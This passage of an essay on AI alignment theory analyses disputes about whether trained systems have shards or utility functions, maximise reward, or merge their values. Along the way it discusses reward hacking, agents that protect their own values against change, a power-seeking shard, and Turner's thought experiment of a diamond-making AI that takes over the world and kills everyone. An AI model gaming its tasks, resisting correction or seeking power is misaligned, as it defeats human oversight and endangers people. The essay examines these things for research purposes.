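4. If there is no such statement, the dispute was verbal. If there is one, they can argue about that instead.

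When both sides can define the disputed word, Chalmers suggests a shortcut: give each sense its own subscript. In arguments about free will, freedom₁ might be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. If both sides agree on how much moral responsibility each kind of freedom brings and how valuable each is, they were probably arguing about the word.

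The result applies only to the two people in the dispute, since others may use the same sentences to express a real disagreement. Many disputes are only partly verbal. The test can also fail if a language has no other words for the matter in question, which Chalmers thinks happens only with very basic concepts. This problem doesn't arise for "goal" here, because people can state each of its three senses without using the word.

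### Sweets and coins

Suppose an agent sets off for home with 10 coins. On the way it buys sweets at a shop for 2 coins. At home it pays 3 coins to get rid of them, and ends up with 5 coins and no sweets. It does the same every day.

One observer describes this as two contextual influences. Near the shop, something in the agent draws it towards sweets, strongly enough to outweigh a loss of up to 2.5 coins. At home, something turns it against sweets, strongly enough to outweigh a loss of up to 3.5 coins. Another observer writes down a single utility function:

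U = coins + v(context) × sweets

Here "sweets" is 1 if the agent has them and 0 if it doesn't, and v is 2.5 at the shop and −3.5 at home. In both places the agent picks the option whose immediate result has the higher U:

- At the shop, buying gives 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 and walking on gives 10, so it buys.
- At home, keeping the sweets gives 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 and paying to be rid of them gives 5, so it pays.

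Both descriptions also predict that the agent would refuse to buy the sweets for 3 coins, and that it would keep them at home if removal cost 4. Their predictions would not differ at any other price in either place. If one observer says that the agent has two conflicting desires and the other that it has one consistent set of preferences, they can stop using the words "desire" and "preference" and find that they expect the same purchases.

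The single function works only because it includes the context. A function of sweets and coins alone would have to score 8 coins with sweets above 10 coins without them but below 5 coins without them, which is impossible if more coins are better.

Now suppose that, before the agent sets off, it can pay 1 coin for a route that avoids the shop. If it pays, it will get home with 9 coins instead of 5. The two-influence description covers only the shop and the home, so it doesn't determine whether the agent will pay. The agent will pay if the influence against sweets is already active at the start and responds to predictions, but not if neither influence is active there. The utility function doesn't determine the choice either, because it scores results without specifying how far ahead the agent looks when it sets off. An agent that considers only the immediate result will compare 9 coins with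 10 and refuse. But an agent that acts on impulse in front of the sweets might still think ahead when they are out of sight. It would then compare 9 coins at home with 5 and accept.

Two observers who disagree about whether the agent will pay therefore disagree about a fact, and they can find out who is right by making the offer. If the agent pays, that is good evidence that it acts on a forecast of its own later choices. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the agent may not think ahead, or it may enjoy carrying the sweets home so much that it considers 5 coins a fair price for the walk.

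### Shards or a utility function

The dispute over whether a trained system has shards or a utility function has the same structure. "It has a utility function" may mean only that its choices fit some function, possibly one that depends on context. "It has shards" may mean only that someone can write its policy as a sum of context-dependent influences. In these senses, both claims are true of nearly any system, as Shah's construction and the kitchen and bedroom fragments showed, so accepting one is no reason to reject the other. Turner even expects minds made of shards to settle into utility maximisers.

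More specific claims can conflict. Suppose someone proposes a utility function in which the maze network values the cheese and the corner, and each extra step counts against a destination. This function is wrong because it omits the effect of straight-line distance that Mini and colleagues found. Its defender can add terms for straight-line distance and for how close the cheese is to the corner. But after a few such additions, the two sides are listing the same influences in different notation.

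Other disagreements remain even if nobody uses "shard" or "utility". People can disagree about whether an edit to the network can weaken the pull of the cheese without changing the pull of the corner, or whether a short formula fitted to some mazes predicts the mouse's behaviour in new ones better than an equally short list of influences. They can also disagree about what will happen to the influences as an AI system becomes more capable. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo is sympathetic to the shard picture but points out that some shards may end up with almost no power. For example, a person who once valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means to an end, and start lying whenever it is useful.

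### Whether rule-followers maximise utility

Ngo's essay is about value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo expects this partly because simple rules are incomplete. A deontologist, whose morality consists of rules such as "don't kill" and "don't lie", may find that two of them clash. According to Ngo, deontologists have no procedure for deciding which rule to follow until they systematise their values.

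Thane Ruthenis replied in the comments that real deontologists hesitate when their rules clash, but then do one thing or the other. Ruthenis models such a person as maximising the sum of two utility functions, u₁ and u₂. Ngo called this "a straightforwardly incorrect model", because the whole point of deontology is to reject maximising utility.

Ruthenis defended the model with a piece of mathematics. A rule makes some actions likely and others unlikely, so we can treat it as a probability for each action and use the logarithm of that probability as the action's utility. Adding the utilities from two rules then gives the same ranking as multiplying their probabilities. Suppose someone can protect a friend only by lying. On its own, their honesty rule gives lying a probability of 1 per cent, and on its own, their loyalty rule gives telling the truth a probability of 2 per cent. The products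 are:

- lying: 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098
- telling the truth: 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198

The truth has the higher score, so the model predicts that the person will tell it.

Ngo answered that this only moves the gap in the rules somewhere else. The result depends on the exact probabilities, but clashes make up only a small part of a person's behaviour, and the rest of it hardly determines those probabilities. In the example, if the honesty rule gives lying a probability of 3 per cent instead of 1, the scores become 0.0294 for lying and 0.0194 for telling the truth, and the model predicts a lie. Yet when only the honesty rule applies, the same change lowers the rate of truth-telling only from 99 per cent to 97.

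Much of the dispute between Ngo and Ruthenis disappears if they stop using the words "utility" and "maximise". Both accept that people somehow choose when their rules clash. Neither thinks that deontologists consciously add up utilities; Ruthenis says the adding happens "under the hood". And because anyone can take the logarithm of a probability, saying only that rule-followers maximise a utility function made from such logarithms adds nothing to a description of what they do.

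However, they still disagree about whether a person's rules have definite strengths before the rules clash. If the rules do, a psychologist could measure their strengths in some dilemmas and use them to predict choices in others, and rewording a dilemma should make little difference. Ngo's view suggests that the choice will depend on which line of reasoning the person happens to follow. In Ngo's example of a runaway trolley, someone may think it right to pull a lever that diverts the trolley and wrong to push a person onto the tracks, but also think that acting by lever is morally no different from acting by hand. These judgements conflict, and the rules themselves don't determine which one the person will revise.

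Ngo and Ruthenis also argued about an agent that cares whether one particular gear in a machine keeps turning. The gear happens to drive the piston. When someone asks about replacing it, the agent decides that it cares about whichever gear drives the piston. Ngo described this as a change in the agent's values, and Ruthenis as the agent discovering what it had valued all along. Both expect it to accept the replacement. Their descriptions differ in substance only if they also disagree about whether, before the question came up, something in the agent already favoured whichever gear drives the piston. Ngo eventually worried that they were "just talking about different things".

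### Whether prompted language models want things

Separating two senses of "want" helps clarify the exchange between Christiano and Kokotajlo over Soares's essay. In the first sense, a system wants something if it keeps returning to a target after setbacks. In the second, it does this with a target that people cannot easily see or change. In 2023 both accepted that a language model with a suitable prompt wants things in the first sense, and that the danger comes from wanting in the second.

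One critic then suggested a plainer message than the one in Soares's essay: language-model agents already want things, and as they become more competent, it will be increasingly scary if what they want conflicts with what humans want. Kokotajlo replied that this was almost exactly the short pitch he had been giving people, and asked whether they agreed after all. They largely agreed about the systems that existed at the time.

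They had not settled whether future systems that manage long projects will want₂ things. One participant thought it plausible that people would keep supplying the long-term aims. Another expected that reinforcement learning would make personal AI agents so much more powerful that many people would use it, and that the agents would end up with goals close to the intended ones but not the same. Kokotajlo was already studying what happens when a model's written reasoning stops accurately reflecting what it is doing. The two participants made different forecasts about training and its effects, and no definition of "want" will show which is right. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, so the agreement about the models of 2023 doesn't automatically apply to current ones.

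### Whether trained agents maximise reward in training

The dispute over reward is also partly about words. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) objects to treating the reward function as an objective. Chris van Merwijk, who worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, asked in the comments what difference the word makes. Someone can call reward an objective and still accept that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations in the model, and that it does not encode the model's own goal. Turner accepted that the disagreement might be about terminology or framing, but thought the earlier paper would have read differently if its authors had fully absorbed the point. Without the word "objective", Turner and van Merwijk describe the training process in much the same way.

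"Maximises reward" is ambiguous too, as an example in *When is reward ever the optimization target* shows. A small network with no input chooses between two arms of a gambling machine. The left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives none, so the network learns always to choose left. If someone swaps the rewards after training stops, the network still chooses left. By the end of training it was collecting as much reward as it could, but it was not choosing the left arm for the sake of reward. People who say it maximised reward and people who say it never tried to can both be right.

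For larger tasks, separating these senses doesn't end the argument, because people also disagree about how much reward an agent will collect during training. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms find the best possible policy, but only under strong conditions. Turner's essay describes one such algorithm, value iteration, which keeps a table of every situation and repeatedly passes the value of each one back to the situations that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, that value would eventually reach the agent's present location, and the agent would set off to get the drug. Real agents don't explore everything, and they shouldn't, because perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on their own heads, as Steven Byrnes remarks.

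Turner also imagines a reflective agent that has so far received a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. The agent can foresee that getting the blueberry would change what it goes after in future, so Turner thinks it could choose to stay out of the maze. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, replied that an agent that can predict how rewards will change it can also predict the rewards themselves, and that any sensible agent of this kind would go for the blueberry unless it had some other reason not to.

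This disagreement remains even if both of them avoid the words "reward", "goal" and "maximise", because it is about whether the agent enters the maze. Cannell suggested running the experiment with EfficientZero, a program that learns to plan ahead, and bet that it would take the blueberry. That would be a fair test of agents that choose actions by predicting reward, but weaker evidence about the agents Turner mainly had in mind, whose training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Christiano expects that even with that kind of training, once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever should lead to reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so training will come to favour the reward-seeking policy.

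Confusing two senses of a term can also lead to a mistake about causes. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that people use the phrase both for exploiting a badly specified reward in training and for gaming a task, as when a language model cheats at chess. Someone who does not separate the two may see a model cheat and infer that a faulty reward must have taught it to. The essay criticises a paper that explains the problem with examples of faulty rewards and then shows models cheating at chess, without examining how they were trained. The ambiguity nearly misled Turner as well, who drafted a partial retraction of the 2022 essay when language models began to game their tasks often, before remembering that its prediction was about systems that seek the reward signal itself.

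### Why the choice of description still matters

Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response would seem to be to declare it over. For researchers this may be too quick, because two descriptions that make the same predictions can still suggest different experiments. Someone who thinks of the sweets agent as two influences might look for what triggers each one, perhaps by showing the agent a picture of sweets at home. Someone who thinks of it as a utility function is more likely to vary the prices. Ruthenis makes a similar point about describing minds in terms of probabilities. The new description may add no mathematical content, but it can still be useful, just as switching from Cartesian to polar coordinates makes some problems much easier.

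The maze research shows that a description can help or hinder. Turner used shard theory to make a correct prediction about distance, but Mini and colleagues dismissed some of the mouse's behaviour because they pictured two competing shards. Descriptions of reward also affect what people work on. Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and instead study how training builds good habits of thought. Someone who accepts the same facts about training but calls the reward function an objective may find it more natural to start by writing a better reward function.

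This is a good reason to take the choice of words seriously, but it doesn't reopen the original question. Chalmers recommends asking what purpose a concept should serve and which candidate serves it best. One description may be better for deciding whether to leave a system unattended, and another for finding the part of a network to edit. The claim that looking for shards will help researchers find that part could be false, and they can test it by looking for shards and seeing whether the edits work.

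A description can also lead people to expect behavior it doesn't imply. To many people, "two influences" will suggest an agent that walks past the shop every day and never learns, while "one utility function" will suggest one that pays 1 coin to avoid the shop. Anyone who finds either expectation obvious should check whether they have a reason for it besides the wording.

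## Whether many contextual values become one goal

The agent that buys sweets and then pays to get rid of them loses 5 coins a day. Whether it will ever stop is a question of fact, and describing it as having "two influences" or "one utility function" doesn't answer that question. The same question arises for a trained AI system if training leaves it with several influences on its decisions, each active in its own contexts. As the system becomes more capable, it may settle on one set of trade-offs, so that someone who has watched it choose in one context can predict its choices in another. It may instead keep making different trade-offs in different contexts. If the influences do merge, it also matters which of them survive.

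Coherence theorists expect a system's many contextual values to merge into one goal, and Turner does too, with qualifications. They could still be wrong, and the proposed ways of merging lead to different results.

### Bargaining between shards

Turner described one way in the comments on *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Turner's essay on misleading terminology. Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory and AI risk, had asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually turn into something like an expected-utility maximiser. Turner thought that many such agents would, and gave the example of one that cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others:

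1. The dog shard becomes active at the wrong moment, and the agent daydreams about dogs when it should be working.
2. The agent does worse overall, so it looks after fewer dogs and also acquires fewer diamonds.
3. Both shards therefore favour a change that stops the daydreaming.
4. Given enough time and the ability to modify itself, the agent removes such conflicts until its shards no longer obstruct one another.

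Suppose a full day's work pays for the care of four dogs and for four diamonds, and daydreaming reduces this to three of each. Both shards then have a reason to end the daydreaming. But a full day's work might also pay for five dogs and three diamonds, or three dogs and five diamonds, and that shared reason doesn't determine how to divide the gain. The division presumably depends on how strong each shard is at the time. The agent might never fix an exchange rate between dogs and diamonds, since the dispute over completeness showed that an agent can avoid waste without one.

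The argument also assumes that the dog shard favours looking after dogs. If it favours thinking about dogs instead, the daydreams are themselves the outcome it favours, and it would lose from the change.

Turner calls the conclusion "somewhat mild". On this view, a utility function is a measure the agent adopts to make its decisions efficient, so its shards would lead it to reject one whose results it could already see were bad. It would not, for instance, adopt one that called for filling the universe with tiny objects that technically count as dogs and diamonds. The agent would become coherent mainly in situations where it expects to act, because it would not spend much computing power on bizarre ones it never expects to meet.

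Dai asked why the agent would stop there, since an explicit utility function representing both values would prevent conflicts even in unforeseen situations. Dai also raised three worries that remain if Turner is right about the bargaining:

- The shards may not be very clever, and could pick a bad utility function by mistake.
- The function could suit the AI and not humans, because the AI's shards and their relative strengths may not match ours.
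- Competition could push the AI to become more like a maximiser before it was ready, or to build other AIs that are more competitive but riskier.

Turner's comments only partly answer these three worries. Turner replied to the worry about mistakes that shards reject bad results they can foresee, but this gives no protection against the ones they can't. Turner set aside practical problems with self-modification and outside influences on the agent's values, saying they would not change the main conclusion. That may be true of the conclusion that shards tend to merge, but Dai was asking whether the merged agent would be safe. The worry about human values is the most serious, because even a perfectly fair bargain among an AI's shards gives no weight to anyone outside the bargain.

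Earlier in the thread, Turner had distinguished two claims that people often conflate. Turner accepts the behavioural claim that people will build AIs that act autonomously to achieve certain tasks, but rejects the mechanistic claim that those AIs will have the internal structure older alignment theory describes. Dai expects something like that structure anyway, partly because people will want to delegate their own goal-directed thinking to machines. Dai's other reason is that no other known kind of motivation looks close to stable in an agent that can examine and rewrite itself, though Dai allows that someone may discover one.

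### From reflexes to bargaining

Shards can bargain only if they can foresee the effects of a bargain, and critics complain that shard theory doesn't explain how they gain this ability. As one critic put it, the theory begins with rules such as "if a diamond is near, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. Researchers already expected AI systems to start as a bag of heuristics and end as something like a rational agent, without knowing what happens in between. According to this critic, shard theory moves that mystery inside the system. In *ricraz's shortform*, a running thread of short posts, Ngo makes the related charge that shard theorists are so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximiser that they neglect how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

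Turner agreed that the gap was substantial, and said that work on pseudocode for planning by shards was under way. Pope and Turner had described some of the intermediate steps in their account of the baby and the juice. If the baby happens to turn round, finds juice and grabs it, the reward strengthens both the turn and the grab, and ties the turn to the baby's belief that there is juice behind it. After many such episodes, the baby has a crude planner that can pick actions by their predicted results. Learning then penalises dithering, such as turning to the juice, then to an adult, then back to the juice.

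This is a plausible route to consistent plans, but it doesn't require the shards themselves to become agents. A single planner that weighs several simple influences would also stop switching back and forth between plans. If that is how it works, the consistency comes from the planner, and "a bargain between shards" loosely describes how the planner combines their influences.

### One shard crowding out the rest

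An agent could also end up with one dominant value because training strengthened that value and neglected the others. Turner describes this in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), which imagines training an AI to make diamonds:

1. Every task in training, from a maze to a game of chess, ends with the AI near a diamond and a reward.
2. The diamond shard helps to earn all these rewards, while a maze-solving shard helps only in mazes. Training therefore strengthens the diamond shard most and makes it active in more and more situations.
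3. Because the diamond shard already secures the reward, other influences have little chance to grow. A concern for human approval stays weak, for example, because approval seldom leads to reward, so the AI seldom thinks about it, so training seldom strengthens such thoughts.
4. As the AI learns to plan, its strongest shard also affects which situations it enters, and so which influences training strengthens next.

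The simple reinforcement rule described earlier gives some support to step 3. Suppose that a network chooses between two actions, and that the contributions of its active shards to the rewarded action are added together. The rule then strengthens each active shard in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gave that action. If no shard favours the action yet, p and 1 − p are both 0.5. If the diamond shard already contributes 4, p is about 0.982 and 1 − p is about 0.018, so a new shard that favours the same action grows about 28 times more slowly than in the first case.

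A commenter doubted that gradient descent favours shards that are already successful, because a single step strengthens everything that would have contributed to the result. This is correct in the example, where two equally active shards get the same increase even if one was stronger before. A shard that forms late gets little strengthening, but one that was there from the start grows alongside the strongest shard. The commenter also expects the order of training events to matter less in larger networks because each step changes them less, although developers usually train larger networks on more data, which could cancel this out. Researchers could test whether order matters by introducing the same rewards in different orders and comparing the trained networks.

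Crowding out may not favour the value the designers wanted. In Turner's own story, the AI also acquires a power-seeking shard because gaining power helps with many kinds of task. Its other shards then have to stop that one from growing at their expense.

### Value systematisation

In Ngo's *Value systematization*, an agent's values merge because it finds a simpler value that covers them. Ngo compares this to the way Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Just as a theory of physics has to balance simplicity against fit with the data, an agent revising its values has to balance simplicity against keeping the values and goals it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. Utilitarianism, which reduces morality to maximising welfare, gives up a lot of conservatism for simplicity, much more than someone gives up by extending their concern from the people around them to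 strangers.

Ngo sketches how this might go in an AI:

1. Early training produces values closely tied to what earned reward. Some are welcome, such as obedience and honesty. Others are welcome only in some contexts, such as curiosity and gaining access to tools, or are there because people rewarded them by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy.
2. At first the AI behaves acceptably, because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of these values.
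3. Gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions. The AI may also reason about how to reconcile its values in a new situation, and further training may build its conclusions into the weights.
4. A broader value takes over, and some of the old ones become mere means to it.

Curiosity and gaining tools might turn into "gaining power over the world", but obedience and human morality might turn into "doing what the human would have wanted". So even if values systematise, the result may or may not be dangerous. Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretisation. An AI that values resources in general, and then trains where money is the only resource, may end up valuing only money. Ngo doubts that AIs will go as far as caring about some trivial pattern of molecules, because their earlier values would count against such a change and large networks have less need than brains to limit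 complexity.

Thane Ruthenis objects that an agent has no reason to replace its many values with a single goal. If it values X, Y and Z, and a simpler W generates all three, it may use W for quick calculations, but it will keep checking that W still serves X, Y and Z. W would replace them only if the agent also valued systematising for its own sake, strongly enough to outweigh its other values.

Ruthenis suggests that apparent systematisation is mostly translation between scales. For example, a person might care only about whether two friends, Alice and Bob, have work. Each has a 90 per cent chance of a job in a strong economy and a 60 per cent chance in a weak one. If each friend in work counts as 1, a strong economy has an expected value of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and a weak one 1.2, so this person campaigns for growth. But an ideal agent with the same values would oppose a growth policy that was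 certain to put both friends out of work, because its value would be 0. Humans sometimes forget why they wanted growth, and Ruthenis regards that as drift.

Ngo replied that a better concept often changes the old values, because it changes how the agent understands them. Before Darwin, for example, people had a vague idea, mixed with theology, that organisms fitted their surroundings, and evolutionary theory changed the idea itself. Ngo also expects highly capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense, such as rules that clash. Another commenter asked why a clash needs correcting, when people often just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. Someone also suggested in the comments that the agent could add an exception for each clash, much as a chess expert's rules become finer and full of exceptions. This would make its choices more consistent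 but its values more complicated.

Ruthenis's objection is persuasive for an agent that deliberately decides what to value. It has less force against training, because gradient descent can replace an agent's values without giving the agent any reason to agree. Ruthenis dismisses explanations based on training because the known human cases come from people doing moral philosophy. That makes those cases weak evidence about gradient descent, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would preserve the old values.

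### The diamond dispute

Turner's diamond plan brings these processes together, and Soares's criticism of it is the most detailed exchange between the two camps on how values merge. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and presents the plan as a made-up but plausible story, without claiming that AI will develop this way:

1. Train a network on large amounts of data, including demonstrations of people moving towards diamonds, so that it forms a concept of a diamond.
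2. Reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things, such as sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. Ideally, only the concept of a diamond separates the rewarded cases from the rest.
3. Give it harder and harder tasks, with a diamond at the end of each. Also offer it gambles, such as two diamonds for certain, with a penalty, or a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds, with a reward. This should teach it to prefer more diamonds on average.
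4. When it understands its own training, it protects its concern for diamonds, because losing that concern would lead to fewer diamonds. It might test changes on a copy of itself, for example, and return to an earlier version if its values shift.
5. Its remaining shards, which include power, reward and games, agree on one stable utility function in what Turner calls a values handshake.

In one case that calls for a handshake, the AI stops to look at nearby diamonds and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it acquired those first, it could still look at the nearby ones later. By the end of the story, the AI has taken over the world and killed everyone. Turner counts this as a success for the purposes of the exercise because the AI makes a great many diamonds.

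Soares first objects that training focused on diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. If the designers add tasks that require real thinking, he argues, the rewards will also promote internal goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that the plan already includes demanding tasks, and that it is fine if some of the AI's values concern understanding the world.

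Soares also expects the AI to pick up goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being near diamonds. Turner counts this among the main worries, but asks why these goals would replace a concern for diamonds rather than form alongside it. He thinks fairly simple changes to the training would probably solve the problem.

Soares thinks the plan will fail once the AI starts examining its own values, because the outcome depends heavily on how it resolves conflicts between them. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about people they can. The stronger feeling doesn't always win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet keep only the unease after reflection.

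Turner agreed that reflection is sensitive in some ways, but saw a straightforward reason for the AI's concern for diamonds to survive it. If the AI decides mainly by how many diamonds will result, it won't adopt a utility function that leads to fewer. Turner thinks the enjoyment of mockery loses out because it conflicts directly with other powerful shards, such as kindness and empathy. Diamonds and staples compete only for materials, so resources can be divided between the shards that favour them. Another commenter doubted that all shards would have equal influence. Those most closely tied to the AI's planning, such as a drive for power or knowledge, might lead it to plan around the others, as people plan around a craving for ice cream.

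Soares points out that the original problem was to build an AI that definitely optimises one simple thing. Solving it would teach researchers how to point an AI at a target in general. Turner had not claimed to solve that problem and thinks posing it was a mistake.

Soares and Turner disagree about three questions of fact: whether the tasks would produce a capable AI, which concepts the rewards would strengthen, and whether diamonds would still dominate the AI's decisions when it began to rewrite itself. Turner's argument about reflection is sound if diamonds do dominate by then, but that is much of what Soares doubts. One commenter suggested training many agents with different reward schemes and studying which came closest to valuing diamonds, but worried that the apparent successes might just be better at lying.

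Turner and Soares judge success by different standards. Suppose the AI spends 40 per cent of its resources on diamonds and the rest on games and power. By Turner's standard, his plan has worked, because the AI makes many diamonds and diamonds are among the things it values. By the standard of the original problem, the plan has failed, although Soares says this AI would be more progress than one that made only a few diamonds. They could agree on every fact about this AI and still disagree about whether it "values diamonds" in the sense that matters. However, Soares also predicts that Turner's plan would probably produce an AI that fills the universe with something other than diamonds, which conflicts with Turner's prediction under either standard.

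### Preference tests on language models

In Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, there is some evidence that preferences become more consistent as language models become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the predicted probability of choosing x over y is

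P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula predicted choices better for more capable models. Circular preferences among three outcomes occurred in less than 1 per cent of cases in the largest models, whereas random choices would produce them a quarter of the time. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, which fits Turner's account of a self-protecting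 agent. Mazeika and colleagues say, however, that this does not show that models actively resist such changes.

The fitted utilities predict a model's answers, so they are goals in the intentional-stance sense. They are not goals in the behavioural sense, because no model had to bring about any of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also found that simple probes could recover the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models. The mechanistic definition requires an internal representation that causes the model's choices. The probes are evidence of the representation, but they don't show that it causes the choices.

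*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which examines how a model's preferences are affected by the setting in which people use it, notes that this method treats leftover inconsistencies as random variation. This matters for the dispute over shards because it can hide preferences that depend on context. If a model chose x over y 90 per cent of the time in one kind of context and 10 per cent in another, pooling the answers would give 50 per cent, and two opposite preferences would look like a tie.

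Other studies suggest that the consistency may not extend far beyond this kind of question. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values implied by models' short answers to everyday dilemmas with those they expressed in longer arguments, and found only low correlations, although alignment training improved the match. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), six models estimated numerically how much a person would value flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the estimates. This shows that a model can be consistent in one kind of answer and inconsistent in another, although the estimates were about someone else's preferences and so don't measure a model's own goals in any of the three senses.

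Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences affect what models do. After reproducing the earlier finding of consistent choices, they gave models tasks and offered them outcomes they had ranked highly in return for good work. In every task and with every model, this produced no better work than offering disliked outcomes or nothing. Direct encouragement did change the quality of the output, so the models were not already doing their best. They may have doubted that anyone would deliver the rewards. Even so, this test is closer to the behavioural sense of a goal, and the stated preferences did not pass it.

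### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They ran each model many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is right, so its error-incoherence is 1.

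Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all well behind today's best systems, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but it also held between shorter and longer attempts at the same question, which were similarly accurate. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were equally or slightly less coherent, though that trend was noisy.

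In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

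The study measures whether a system produces the same outcome each time, which is something like having a goal in the behavioural sense. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. If the error falls from 60 units of bias and 40 of variance to 2 and 8, error-incoherence doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, although variance has fallen by four-fifths. A system that nearly always succeeds and occasionally slips at random would score close to 1, and few people would say that it had no goal. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the rewards were not badly specified. They worry that with a badly specified objective, consistent pursuit of the wrong thing would come to dominate as models improved.

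High error-incoherence isn't evidence for shards either. A mouse that always goes to the corner in one maze and always to the cheese in another has preferences that change with the context, but it makes the same choice every time it repeats a maze. Its error-incoherence would therefore be 0 on any maze where it went to the wrong place. To find out whether contextual values merge, researchers would have to compare choices across contexts and follow the same system as it changes.

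Researchers could, for example, train a model to make one trade-off between speed and accuracy when writing programs and another when answering letters, then continue training it on other work and test both trade-offs at intervals. If one shard displaces the others, the trade-off that the later work uses more should spread to the other setting. If the model systematises its values, it should start to make consistent choices in settings that neither trade-off covered. Bargaining should bring the two trade-offs together mainly where the difference between them makes the model both slower and less accurate, and only if the model can predict that loss.

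## Whether goal pursuit carries over to new situations

A second question of fact is whether a system that pursues a target well in some contexts pursues the same target in others. Skill, persistence and target can carry over separately. A removal firm brings the same skill and determination to every job, but delivers to a different address each time. Langosco and colleagues' mouse kept both its skill and its unintended target, the corner, in new mazes. Shah objected to jbkjr that predicting a system correctly so far doesn't show what it will do in a new kind of situation, so the best evidence comes from studies that change the situation.

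### Soares's expectation and a rival prediction

Soares wrote in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) that AI systems would come to want more things as they became able to finish long projects, and that it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if they didn't. A critic predicted in the comments that AI could do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness".

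The critic gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that beat a random novel from an American bookstore at least half the time. The judges would be blinded human raters, or language models that mostly agreed with such raters. If AI could do this, the critic was 85 per cent confident that AIs about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it, which makes the whole prediction about 60 per cent likely. The critic expected most real-world agency to come from a program that prompts the model in a loop to plan, criticise, act and summarise, rather than from the model itself.

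Others replied that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", which was the point in dispute. One of them thought a good measure would take many more scientific insights. The critic answered that a bet needs only human judges. The two sides could ask a random group of alignment researchers how strongly a system seemed to want things, and cancel the bet if the answers were unclear. The critic also asked what Soares had observed in GPT models that showed they did not want much. This is a fair question, because anyone who can recognise a lack of wanting should be able to say what wanting would look like.

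Another commenter proposed calling a system tool-like if it isn't useful to describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being that of a powerful optimiser that resists correction. A calculator qualifies because it has no preferences about anything beyond the calculation, and it still qualifies when built into a larger machine that does have such preferences. A model that tries to fix a program only when asked has a conditional preference, so it can also qualify. The commenter thought that models trained only to predict varied text came close to meeting the criterion, but that systems trained on rare and distant rewards did not.

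If Soares's minimal claim is right, agents that finish long tasks will keep returning to the task's target after setbacks. The warning about shutdown depends on a stronger claim, that some target stays the same when the assignment changes. The critic should expect agents to finish long tasks while their targets change with their instructions.

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This confirms Soares's minimal claim, which was almost true by definition. The critic was right that long tasks don't require one visible aim behind all of an agent's work. A model's target changes with the request, so the same model can repair a payroll program for one customer and a video game for another.

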